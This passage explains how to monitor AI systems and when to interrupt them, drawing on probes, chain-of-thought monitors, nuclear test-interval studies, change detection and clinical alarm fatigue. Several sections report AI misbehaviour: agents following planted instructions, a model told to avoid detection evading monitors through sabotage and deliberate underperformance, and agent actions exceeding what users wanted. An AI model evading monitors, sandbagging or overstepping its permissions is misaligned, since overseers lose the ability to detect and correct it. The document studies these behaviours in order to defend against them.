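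The best arrangement combined a probe with a language model that monitored text. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, less than a tenth of all prompts, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes with a high AUROC also work as alarms. In one test, an AI agent read tool results that contained planted instructions, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and so considers the test too small for a firm conclusion. Still, the two results are mathematically compatible.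 If 8 percent of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the rest score lower than every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.92. Any threshold that allows only 5 percent false alarms is then too high to catch any harmful cases.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The operator should set the false-alarm limit for the whole task, as Gao recommends, rather than for each check.

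Setting a threshold reliably requires more data than many operators have. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m fault-free cases. If the true false-alarm rate were above 5 percent, the chance that all m cases would stay at or below that threshold would be less than 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5 percent only when m reaches 59. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in service. In Gao's tests, thresholds intended for 10 percent false alarms produced 19 to 20 percent on new data. Updating the model can also change its activations, so the operator should repeat the test after each update.

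### Reading the chain of thought

A person can read a chain of thought without training a classifier, but an operator with many conversations will usually have another language model read it. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the computing cost. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with text monitors on agents' work. The probes covered every step, but some of the text monitors ran on only about every fourth step to save money. On some steps, the text monitor refused to give a score or its provider blocked the request. An operator should record a refusal as a missing reading, not as a pass.

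The chain of thought is useful only if the model needs it to reach its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this as one of five conditions for monitoring and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a related finding from the MonitorBench test suite that monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly changed the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it.

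OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the new model's monitorability, the extent to which monitors can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the measurements. A model performed a task, and a monitor then answered a question about what the model had done. One monitor read only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and a third read everything.

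Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than those limited to actions. But both the monitor that read only the chain of thought and the one that read everything did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to Astra's shorter chains, some of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in some cases. For example, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them.

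Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on competition maths problems with no written reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems rated at 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI tested how well models follow instructions about the form or wording of their chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent. As models get better at shaping this text on request, it becomes weaker evidence of how they reached their answers.

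When testers told Astra to avoid detection, monitors that read only the chain of thought missed much more misbehavior. Monitors that also read the actions were far better at detecting sabotage, but could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests where Astra was told to avoid detection, and that it found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in unrelated text. The company is reporting on its own product, but it had little to gain from publishing a decline.

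Future designs could weaken this signal further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts were less worried about the readability of Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought.

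A chain of thought that describes a harmful plan gives an operator good reason to investigate, but an innocuous one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An empty chain of thought should count as a missing reading, as should a monitor's refusal.

### Who has access to which signal

The developer of a model can usually obtain all four signals. For a deployer, access depends mainly on whether the model runs on its own computers:

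| Signal | Deployer running a downloadable model | Deployer using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | From inputs or activations, usually compared with the deployer's own past data | From inputs only |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Only if the vendor returns probabilities, or by repeating requests |
| Activation probe | Yes, with enough labelled runs | Only if the vendor runs it |
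| Chain of thought | Yes, if the model writes one | Full text, a summary or nothing |

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of a model's chain of thought vendors provide. Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI returns only summaries. Google displays the full text in its web console but sends a customer's program only an unreadable signed code. A deployer that builds its monitor around one vendor's chain of thought may lose that signal when it changes vendor.

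Summaries may also be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of them were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Outside evaluators, like customers, can lack access to the chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

A deployer could ask the vendor to run a probe and return its score with each answer. The vendor would not have to reveal the model's weights or activations, and the deployer could log the score and choose its own threshold. The contract should require the vendor to give notice when it changes the model or the probe, since a score of 0.8 may then mean something different.

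### Whether internal signals catch different faults

Gao makes a theoretical argument for caution about what activations can add. A model calculates its activations from its input and fixed weights, so they contain no information from anywhere else. Once an observer knows everything that entered the model (O), the activations (A) provide no further information about the outcome (Y), or I(Y; A | O) = 0. An ideal monitor with the same input could therefore match any probe. Real monitors are far from ideal, so a probe can still help by making the information easier to find.

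*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that predicted whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the activations from the original run. Others used activations that the same model produced from a paraphrase, the same text in another format, or the text with an added introduction. The original activations always gave the best average results, but their lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014 AUROC. The lead was larger when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour. The models gave one-word answers with reasoning switched off, so the gap could be larger or smaller in longer tasks.

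Oldfield and colleagues also found that they didn't need to save the activations, because running the exact text through the same model again gave nearly identical results. An operator can therefore log the text and the model version, and apply a new probe to old conversations.

Other evidence suggests that probes and text monitors make partly different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe's results by adding text monitors that, on their own, performed worse than the probe. But combining the probe with the strongest text monitor was no more accurate than using that monitor alone, though it took less computation.

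To check whether a probe improves detection, an operator can test it and the outside monitor on the same known faults. Suppose the outside monitor misses 20 out of 100 faults and the probe misses 30. If the misses are independent, about 6 faults will be missed by both. If the probe misses all 20 that the outside monitor misses, it adds nothing to detection, even though it catches 70 faults on its own.

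Bad input data is the most likely cause of faults that the internal signals all miss together. When the water plant's chlorine sensor reads too high but still within the normal range, the controller's activations look the same as when it is working properly. The reading is close to the training data, the model may be quite certain, and any reasoning it writes will be sensible.

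## Scheduling planned interruptions

A fault that no monitor can detect lasts until somebody looks for it. The operator of the invented water plant therefore has to take the chlorine controller out of service from time to time, even when every signal looks normal. Frequent inspections find faults sooner, but each one carries the risks of a hand-over, and beyond a certain frequency the inspections do more harm than the faults they find.

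### The inspection-interval formula

Suppose the operator inspects the controller every T days and each inspection does c units of harm. Spread over the interval, that is c/T a day. Faults start at a rate of r per day, and each does h units of harm a day until the next inspection. As with the weekly log review, a fault that starts at a random time stays hidden for half the interval on average, or T/2 days. The total is

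daily cost = c/T + r·h·T/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + r·h/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(r·h))

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the daily cost is √(2c·r·h).

At the plant, c is 2 units for a controlled hand-over and h is 1 unit a day. The fault probability of 0.001 per reading makes r about 0.01 a day. The best interval is then √(4/0.01) = 20 days, at a cost of 0.2 units a day:

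| Days between inspections | Daily cost of inspections | Daily cost of hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.425 |

If each inspection required an abrupt halt costing 10 units, the best interval would be about 45 days and the daily cost would be 0.45 units. A gentler stop therefore also lets the operator inspect more often.

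The formula slightly overstates the harm from hidden faults, because a controller that is already faulty cannot become faulty again. An exact calculation gives about 21 days instead of 20. The formula also assumes that an inspection finds every fault, which is a more serious problem. If each inspection has only an even chance of finding any given fault, faults last 1.5 × T on average, and the best interval falls to about 12 days. If instead the test always finds half the kinds of fault and never finds the other half, inspecting more often doesn't help with the kinds it misses, and the best interval for the rest rises to 28 days. An operator who knows only that the test finds half of all faults therefore can't tell whether to inspect more or less often.

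### How precise the interval has to be

Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) derived a version of this formula in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* for standby equipment in nuclear power plants, which has to work only when needed. In their version, the drawback of a test is that the equipment can't respond while it is being tested. If a test takes τ hours and the equipment fails λ times an hour, it is unavailable for a fraction τ/T + λT/2 of the time, and the best interval T is √(2τ/λ). With a ten-hour test and one failure in 10,000 hours, this comes to 447 hours, or about 19 days.

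The exact interval matters little. In this example, any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps the unavailability within 10 percent of its minimum. The same proportions hold at the water plant, where any interval from 13 to 31 days is at most 10 percent worse than the best one.

Uncertainty about the failure rate has a limited effect on the best interval, which depends on the rate's square root. Lofgren and colleagues consider equipment that takes four hours to test and fails about three times in a million hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from one to ten. The best interval then lies between 894 and 2,828 hours, or roughly five weeks to four months. If the operator uses the best estimate, 1,633 hours, and the true failure rate is the highest in the range, unavailability is still less than 20 percent above its minimum. At the water plant, the operator would probably gain more from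 improving the test than from refining the estimate of r.

Lofgren and colleagues also allow for tests that staff can stop partway. If the equipment can return to service at once when needed, the test time counts as lost only in proportion to the chance that the return fails. If the return fails one time in ten, a tenth of the test time counts as lost, and the best interval between tests is about a third as long as for a test that can't be stopped.

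### Nuclear tests that caused shutdowns

Lofgren and colleagues assume that tests cause no failures, but nuclear operators had seen tests shut down reactors and wear out equipment. *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, around 1991) compares the risk a test detects with the risk it causes. It measures both as core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year.

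They name four ways in which a test can add risk, and each has an equivalent at the water plant. A test can disturb the process, as when dosing stops during a hand-over. It can wear out equipment, such as the valve that staff use to switch to fixed dosing. Staff can restore the system wrongly, for example by leaving test settings in the controller. The system is also unavailable during the test.

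The clearest result concerns the main steam isolation valves in boiling water reactors, which close the pipes that carry steam out of the containment. A mistake while testing them can force the reactor to shut down, and other safety systems then have to work. When the valves were tested every three months, the risk from failures that the test detects was 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about one accident in 1.9 million years of operation. The risk from shutdowns caused by the test was 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The two risks were equal at an interval of about 50 days, and at shorter intervals the test caused more risk than it detected. Kim and colleagues therefore judged that testing every two weeks, as one plant did, was counterproductive.

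The total risk is also lowest at the break-even point, because the detected risk corresponds to the hidden-fault term in the formula. The two-weekly test was therefore counterproductive in the sense that testing less often would have been safer, but this doesn't mean the plant would have been safer without any test. *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, a later paper by Kim, Martorell and colleagues, gives a break-even point of 54 days. By the same arithmetic, a two-weekly test carries about twice the total risk of one every 54 days.

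These figures rest on little data. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, used data from 30 reactors for a single year, 1985. Valve tests caused three of the nine relevant shutdowns that year. The team also assumed that every plant tested quarterly, although some tested more often, which would make each test look riskier than it was. Even so, two weeks would be the best interval only if the chance that a test causes a shutdown were about fifteen times lower than their estimate of 6.7 percent. The conclusion that testing every two weeks is too frequent is therefore more reliable than the figure of 54 days.

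For other tests, Kim and colleagues could work out only part of the comparison. A weekly test of the system that stops the turbine from spinning too fast had caused six shutdown events, but their risk model didn't include the valves being tested, so they couldn't calculate the benefit. Two other tests had caused no events in the 1985 data, but the team concluded only that it needed more data, not that the tests were harmless.

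Lengthening the valve test's interval from 91 to 150 days would raise the total risk from 6.99 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.64 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Kim and colleagues call this 38 percent increase marginal, as it amounts to one additional accident in almost four million reactor-years. They advise against making an interval much more than twice as long, because people who rarely perform a test may make more mistakes in it. The formula leaves this out because it treats c as fixed. At the water plant, staff who stay in practice by handing over every 20 days may turn a 2-unit hand-over into a 4-unit one if they do it only every 80 days.

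### Wear and needless shutdowns

Kim and colleagues also studied emergency diesel generators, which supply a nuclear plant if the grid fails. Each test start wears the engine a little, and they assume this wear makes it more likely to fail both during the wait and when it has to start. Monthly tests detected more risk than they caused until the 61st test, about five years after the last overhaul, and quarterly tests until the 111th, about 28 years after the overhaul. Although quarterly tests remained beneficial for longer, their total risk at the end of that period was about three times that of monthly tests at the end of theirs. The wear figures came from studies of various generators, and the researchers urge caution about the results. If the pattern is right, overhauling a machine sooner may be better than testing it less.

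A Canadian study found that meeting a regulator's target can require more testing than is safest. *Determination of the Optimal Surveillance Test Interval for Shutdown System Number 1* (Cho and Jiang, 2006) modelled a three-channel system that shuts the reactor down when two channels signal danger. Staff test one channel at a time, and during the test a single wrong signal from another channel is enough to cause a shutdown. A needless shutdown strains the plant's power supply, which the reactor needs for cooling.

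With tests lasting an hour, the probability of core damage was lowest at 61 tests a year, or one every six days. To meet the availability target for the channels, the operator would need about 72, or one every five days. The target accounts for whether the shutdown system would work when needed, but not for the harm from needless shutdowns. The difference between 61 and 72 tests is small, and the model covers only one type of signal. Longer tests increased the risk from needless shutdowns, so shortening the test may help more than adjusting the schedule.

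### Longer intervals through online monitoring

If a passive monitor promptly reveals some kinds of fault, planned inspections are needed only for the rest. Suppose the kinds revealed by the monitor at the water plant make up 75 percent of faults. Hidden faults then start at a rate of 0.0025 a day instead of 0.01. The best interval between inspections doubles to 40 days, and the daily cost halves to 0.1 units, not counting the monitor's false alarms.

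Repairs use up part of that saving. Revealed faults occur at 0.0075 a day, and if each requires a 2-unit hand-over, they reduce the saving by 0.015 units a day. One needless hand-over about every 24 days would cancel the remaining 0.085 units a day. A monitor that causes false stops more often than this does more harm than it prevents, even though it finds three-quarters of the faults.

Engineers call the share of dangerous faults that such checks reveal the diagnostic coverage. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, treats 60 percent as the start of low coverage, 90 percent as medium and 99 percent as high. At the invented plant, these would give the following intervals:

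| Faults the monitor reveals | Best interval | Daily cost before false alarms and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 0.20 |
| 60% | 32 days | 0.13 |
| 75% | 40 days | 0.10 |
| 90% | 63 days | 0.06 |
| 99% | 200 days | 0.02 |

The long intervals depend heavily on the coverage figure. If a vendor claims 99 percent but the true figure is 90, inspecting every 200 days costs an operator 0.11 units a day, almost twice the cost at the right interval.

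In a more recent report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics*, Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues (2023) address the same question for American nuclear plants. Digital safety equipment often tests itself continuously, without anyone taking a channel out of service, and they propose three ways to use these self-tests when lengthening an interval. If the added risk is acceptable without relying on the self-tests, the operator uses them only to check that the equipment stays reliable after the change. If it isn't, the operator can count the faults they reveal as repairable, so if they reveal 90 percent of faults, only 10 percent remain hidden for the full interval. If that still isn't enough, staff split the test procedure and lengthen the interval only for some parts of it. This last approach would suit the water plant,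 where staff could check the controller's arithmetic rarely but still compare the chlorine sensor with hand samples every few days, without stopping anything.

Muhlheim and colleagues tried the approach with data from a working plant that proposed to lengthen the interval between certain tests from 184 days to 18 months. The added core damage frequency was negligible, below about 10⁻⁸ a year. But the system being tested had so many backups that even its complete failure would barely have changed the plant's risk. The result supports the longer interval for that system and offers little evidence that self-tests can justify longer intervals for systems whose failure would matter more. Muhlheim and colleagues recommend a trial on such a system.

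In the plant's records, the equipment itself or attentive staff had found over 90 percent of reported failures. This is encouraging, but it is not the diagnostic coverage, which also counts failures that nobody found. The team could not calculate the coverage without the vendor's confidential design data. The records also contained ten apparent cases of drift, in which a measurement slowly moves away from the true value. Seven of them seem to have come from the device that staff used for testing. An inspector with a faulty instrument could likewise report a fault in a working chlorine controller, or cause one by adjusting it.

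The team estimates the rate of faults that have never occurred as (x + ½)/t, where x is the number of events and t the observation time. After a year without a fault, the water plant's operator would estimate r as 0.5/365, or about 0.0014 a day, and inspect every 54 days. The estimate's reliability depends on how well the inspections detect the fault. If they could not have detected it, a year without finding one provides no evidence about r.

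The self-tests need checking too. Muhlheim and colleagues require periodic tests of them, unless their failures would be noticed without a test or the risk analysis shows that those failures don't matter. At each planned inspection, the water plant's staff could feed the monitor a recorded series of faulty readings and check that it raises an alarm.

### Software does not wear out

The formula assumes that new faults appear at a steady rate, which is reasonable for a pump that corrodes or a sensor that gets dirty. Muhlheim and colleagues point out that software, by contrast, does not wear out. They add that any program may contain flaws, but a flaw has no effect until something triggers it. They are writing about conventional safety software, but the same is true of a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. If the network sets the wrong dose for water from melting snow, it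 has had that flaw since the plant installed it.

Repeating the same test on unchanged software therefore reveals little, because the controller will give the same doses as last month, apart from small rounding differences. Each inspection should include inputs that earlier ones didn't cover, such as unusual readings from the log or simulated readings for the coming season. The time of day can also matter. An inspector who examined NASA's runway-tracking network only at nine in the morning would have missed its failures in afternoon shadow.

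For flaws that depend on inputs, it may be better to schedule inspections by the number of unfamiliar inputs than by elapsed time. A controller that has seen only ordinary river water for three months has had few chances to fail in a new way, while one flood may bring more new conditions in a day than the rest of the year. The operator could inspect the controller after a set number of readings that lie far from the training data. This schedule would still miss errors on familiar inputs.

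Updates are often the best occasion of all. Suppose the vendor updates the controller monthly and each update has a 15 percent chance of introducing a fault. That accounts for about half of the faults in the invented example, and the rest still start at random times. Twelve inspections a year then cost the following, depending on when they take place:

| Time of the monthly inspection | Daily cost |
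|---|---|
| Just after each update | 0.14 |
| At times unrelated to the updates | 0.22 |
| Just before each update | 0.29 |

The operator does the same amount of work in all three cases. If staff inspect just before an update, any fault the update introduces stays in place for a whole month. If the vendor supplies a second copy of the controller, staff can test the new version on it before installing it, without affecting the town's water. The arrangement works only if the operator knows when updates happen, which is another reason for the contract to require notice of them. Muhlheim and colleagues also want staff to check regularly that the software version and settings are still the approved ones. Staff could do this without an interruption by comparing hashes, if the vendor makes that possible.

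If 100 plants run the same controller, a software fault affects all of them, so h is 100 times as high, but inspecting one copy covers the software at every plant. With the other figures unchanged, the best interval between these shared inspections falls from 20 days to 2. Sensors and pumps still need to be checked at each plant, because inspecting them at one plant gives no evidence about their condition at another.

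Scheduling interruptions by the calendar is still useful for checking whatever changes with time. This includes the sensors, the pump, the river, and any AI system that keeps learning while in use, since each day's training can introduce a new fault. It also includes the fallback controller, which is more like the standby equipment in the nuclear studies than the AI controller is. The AI controller works all day, so some of its faults show up in the water, but the fallback, like the seized backup pump, can fail unnoticed until the plant needs it. Every planned hand-over tests the fallback, which is a reason not to let the interval grow too long, even if the AI controller seems to need little inspection.

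## Deciding when an alarm should interrupt the system

Between planned inspections, the operator of the invented water plant relies on the monitor, which estimates the probability that the controller is faulty. That estimate might be 13 percent one afternoon and 65 percent another. Interrupting the controller at every suspicion of a fault would do more harm than most faults, but waiting for near certainty could leave a real fault in place for weeks.

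### Comparing the belief with the cost of a stop

Suppose the operator has to decide once, now. If a stop does c units of harm and avoids H units when the fault is real, it avoids b × H units on average at a belief of b, so it is worthwhile if

b > c/H

With planned inspections every 40 days, a fault left alone would run for 20 more days on average and do 20 units of harm. A controlled hand-over does 2 units of harm, so its threshold is 2/20, or 10 percent. An abrupt halt does 10 units, so its threshold is 50 percent.

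Doctors use the same reasoning to decide on treatment. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original version by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease treating and not treating are equally good choices. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is the net gain from treating a sick patient and the harm is the net loss from treating a healthy one. A hand-over at the plant gains 20 − 2 = 18 units if the controller is faulty and loses 2 if it is sound, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 18/2), which is again 10 percent.

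The threshold for a hand-over depends on the timing of planned inspections and the share of faults an inspection would find. Just after a planned inspection, the threshold is about 5 percent, because a new fault could run for almost 40 days. If the next inspection is only two days away, an additional stop is never worthwhile, but staff can bring the planned one forward with little disruption. If an inspection would find only half of all faults, the threshold doubles.

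A low threshold also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the belief. If scarce fault data leave the belief anywhere from 15 to 85 percent, the whole range is above the 10 percent threshold for a hand-over, so the operator should choose a hand-over. If only an abrupt halt is possible, the range includes the 50 percent threshold, so the operator needs better data to decide.

### Waiting for the next reading

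The one-time rule doesn't account for another reading arriving soon. Suppose the controller has given two odd readings in a row since its last inspection, and the belief is 13.5 percent. A hand-over now would avoid 2.7 units of harm on average and cause 2, a net gain of 0.7.

If the operator waits for one more reading, there is a 12.5 percent chance that it will be odd too. In that case, the operator's belief in a real fault rises to 65 percent, and a hand-over gains about 11 units. Otherwise the belief falls to 6 percent and the operator leaves the controller running. The expected gain from waiting is 0.125 × 11, or about 1.4 units, twice the gain from stopping at once. Waiting does little harm, because even a real fault causes only 0.1 units of harm between readings. It would be the wrong choice for a machine that could injure someone before the next reading.

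The operator can compare simple waiting rules over the long run. If each reading is odd with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of readings until k odd ones in a row is (1 − pᵏ)/((1 − p)pᵏ). A sound controller has p = 0.05 and a faulty one p = 0.6, which gives the following results, with costs in units a day:

| Odd readings in a row before a hand-over | Two | Three | Four |
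|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between false stops | 42 days | 842 days | 46 years |
| Average detection delay | 0.4 days | 0.9 days | 1.7 days |
| Cost of false stops | 0.048 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| Harm done during the delay | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Costs that are the same for each rule | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Of the fixed 0.115 units, 0.1 comes from the planned inspections and the faults that only they can find, and 0.015 comes from hand-overs prompted by real faults. Waiting for a third odd reading doubles the detection delay but reduces the total by about a quarter, because it almost eliminates false stops. Waiting for a fourth increases the total, because the extra delay adds more than the wait saves. If every alarm led to an abrupt halt, waiting for four odd readings would be best.

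The table slightly exaggerates the advantage of waiting. A false stop also serves as an inspection, so staff could restart the 40-day clock after each one. That would reduce the total for stopping after two odd readings to about 0.14, which is still worse than waiting for three.

The assumption that readings are independent matters far more. If a dirty sensor makes each odd reading 50 percent likely to be followed by another, a working controller will produce three in a row about every nine days instead of every 842 days. The false stops alone then cause a loss of more than 0.2 units a day, so the operator would be better off without the monitor.

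### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied this problem for about a century under the name quickest change detection. A stream of data follows one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the observer wants to detect the change as soon as possible without too many false alarms. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), the work began with factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's early scheme raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. It was easy to use but slow to detect small changes, because it ignored earlier measurements.

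E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. After each reading xₙ, the monitor calculates

Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))}, starting from W₀ = 0

Here f₁ is the probability of the reading if there is a fault, f₀ is its probability if there is none, and the logarithm is natural. The monitor raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold. W never falls below zero, so a long run of good readings can't cancel out evidence of a later fault.

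At the plant, an odd reading adds log(0.6/0.05) = 2.48 to W and a normal one subtracts 0.86. The sequence odd, odd, normal, odd, odd takes W to 2.48, 4.97, 4.10, 6.59 and 9.07. With a threshold of 7.5, the last reading sets off an alarm, although the sequence never contains three odd readings in a row. This threshold gives a false stop about every 1,490 days and a delay of about 0.74 days, both better than waiting for three in a row. But it saves less than one unit a year, so the plant could reasonably keep the simpler rule.

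Halme and Koivunen also give a guarantee that needs no simulation. With a threshold of b, the average time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ readings. For b = 7.5, that is about 1,800 readings, or 180 days. The actual interval at the plant is eight times as long, so an operator who relies on the guarantee will probably set the threshold too high and detect faults later.

In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev applied a threshold to the belief itself. If a fault is equally likely to start at each reading, this rule gives the best balance between the probability of a false alarm and the average delay. It resembles the one-time rule, but its threshold accounts for the value of waiting. An operator who wants at most one alarm in five to be false can set the threshold at 80 percent, provided the probabilities behind the belief are right. Unlike Shiryaev's rule, CUSUM doesn't require an estimate of how often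 faults start, which may be the hardest figure to obtain. In simulations by Halme and Koivunen with equally frequent false alarms, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, while Shiryaev's rule was faster when the change came later.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point in an answer where a model starts inventing things. A CUSUM with learned evidence weights raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, while a detector that judged each token separately took 31 at the same false-alarm rate. These delays count only the cases that the CUSUM caught. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens, which leaves much room for improvement.

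A rule tuned on one system can fail on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers set CUSUM thresholds on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on another signal detected more of the drift but raised alarms in up to half of the stable conversations.

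*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing the fairness of clinical risk models, found that false alarms can be concentrated in a few runs. At one CUSUM threshold, all 27 came from 5 of 48 runs. A higher threshold removed false alarms for one group of patients but let a degraded model keep scoring patients for longer. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold. An operator should first decide how many false alarms are acceptable, then calibrate the monitor on fault-free data from the place where it will be used.

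### Rare faults and second checks

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare enough. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a million sessions, and one session in 10,000 contains a serious fault (these figures are invented too). A monitor detects 95 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other sessions. It flags 95 of the 100 faulty sessions but also 9,999 sound ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real.

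A second check of the flagged sessions can improve this considerably. If it detects 90 percent of the faults it is given, and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms, about 86 real alarms and 500 false ones remain. The result depends on whether the checks make their mistakes independently:

| Checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
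| Both, with independent errors | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| Both, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

If a person needs five minutes to review an alarm, reviewing the alarms from the first check alone takes about 840 hours. Adding an independent second check cuts this to about 49 hours, but the second check also rejects nine or ten real alarms. It can't recover the five faults that the first check missed, because it runs only on sessions that the first check flagged.

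Two AI checks are unlikely to be fully independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine AI models on 1,000 labelling tasks. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 tasks, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. None of these studies tested fault alarms, but they are a good reason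 not to multiply the error rates of two AI checks without measuring how much their errors overlap.

A second check can remove many false alarms even when it isn't independent of the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast filter first decides whether an action looks dangerous. If it does, the same model examines the same information again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the second check reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both checks could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 percent.

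At the water plant, a hand sample would be a better second check than another AI model reading the same sensor.

### Alarm fatigue

These calculations assume that people respond to the last alarm of the day as carefully as to the first. Hospitals have some of the best evidence on whether they do, because many already use AI to warn staff about patients who may be deteriorating.

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated its second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at each site, they had to set thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, which is further evidence that a threshold set elsewhere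 may not fit. At these thresholds, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same model in 31,951 hospital stays without showing its predictions to staff. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted once per patient, and 24 when counted at each prediction. The second figure is closer to what staff experience if the model keeps repeating its alerts. The study used a version that had not been adapted to the hospitals, so a local version would probably do better.

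Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a later, important one. An operator who mutes repeated alarms should therefore still let a much stronger signal through.

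Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, chose an alarm threshold based on how many alarms staff could manage. They studied 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed hospital in South Korea, where a model predicts cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to intensive care. At the threshold set by a standard statistical method, which weights detecting events and avoiding false alarms equally, the model caught 78 percent of events but produced 19.2 alarms per 100 patient-days. The researchers considered 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days manageable and chose a threshold that produced 6.4. In a full hospital, that would reduce daily alarms from about 136 to 45. The model then caught only 59 percent of events, and its average warning time fell from 255 to 219 minutes. Several of the researchers work for the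 company that makes the model, but they openly report the drop in detection and warning time.

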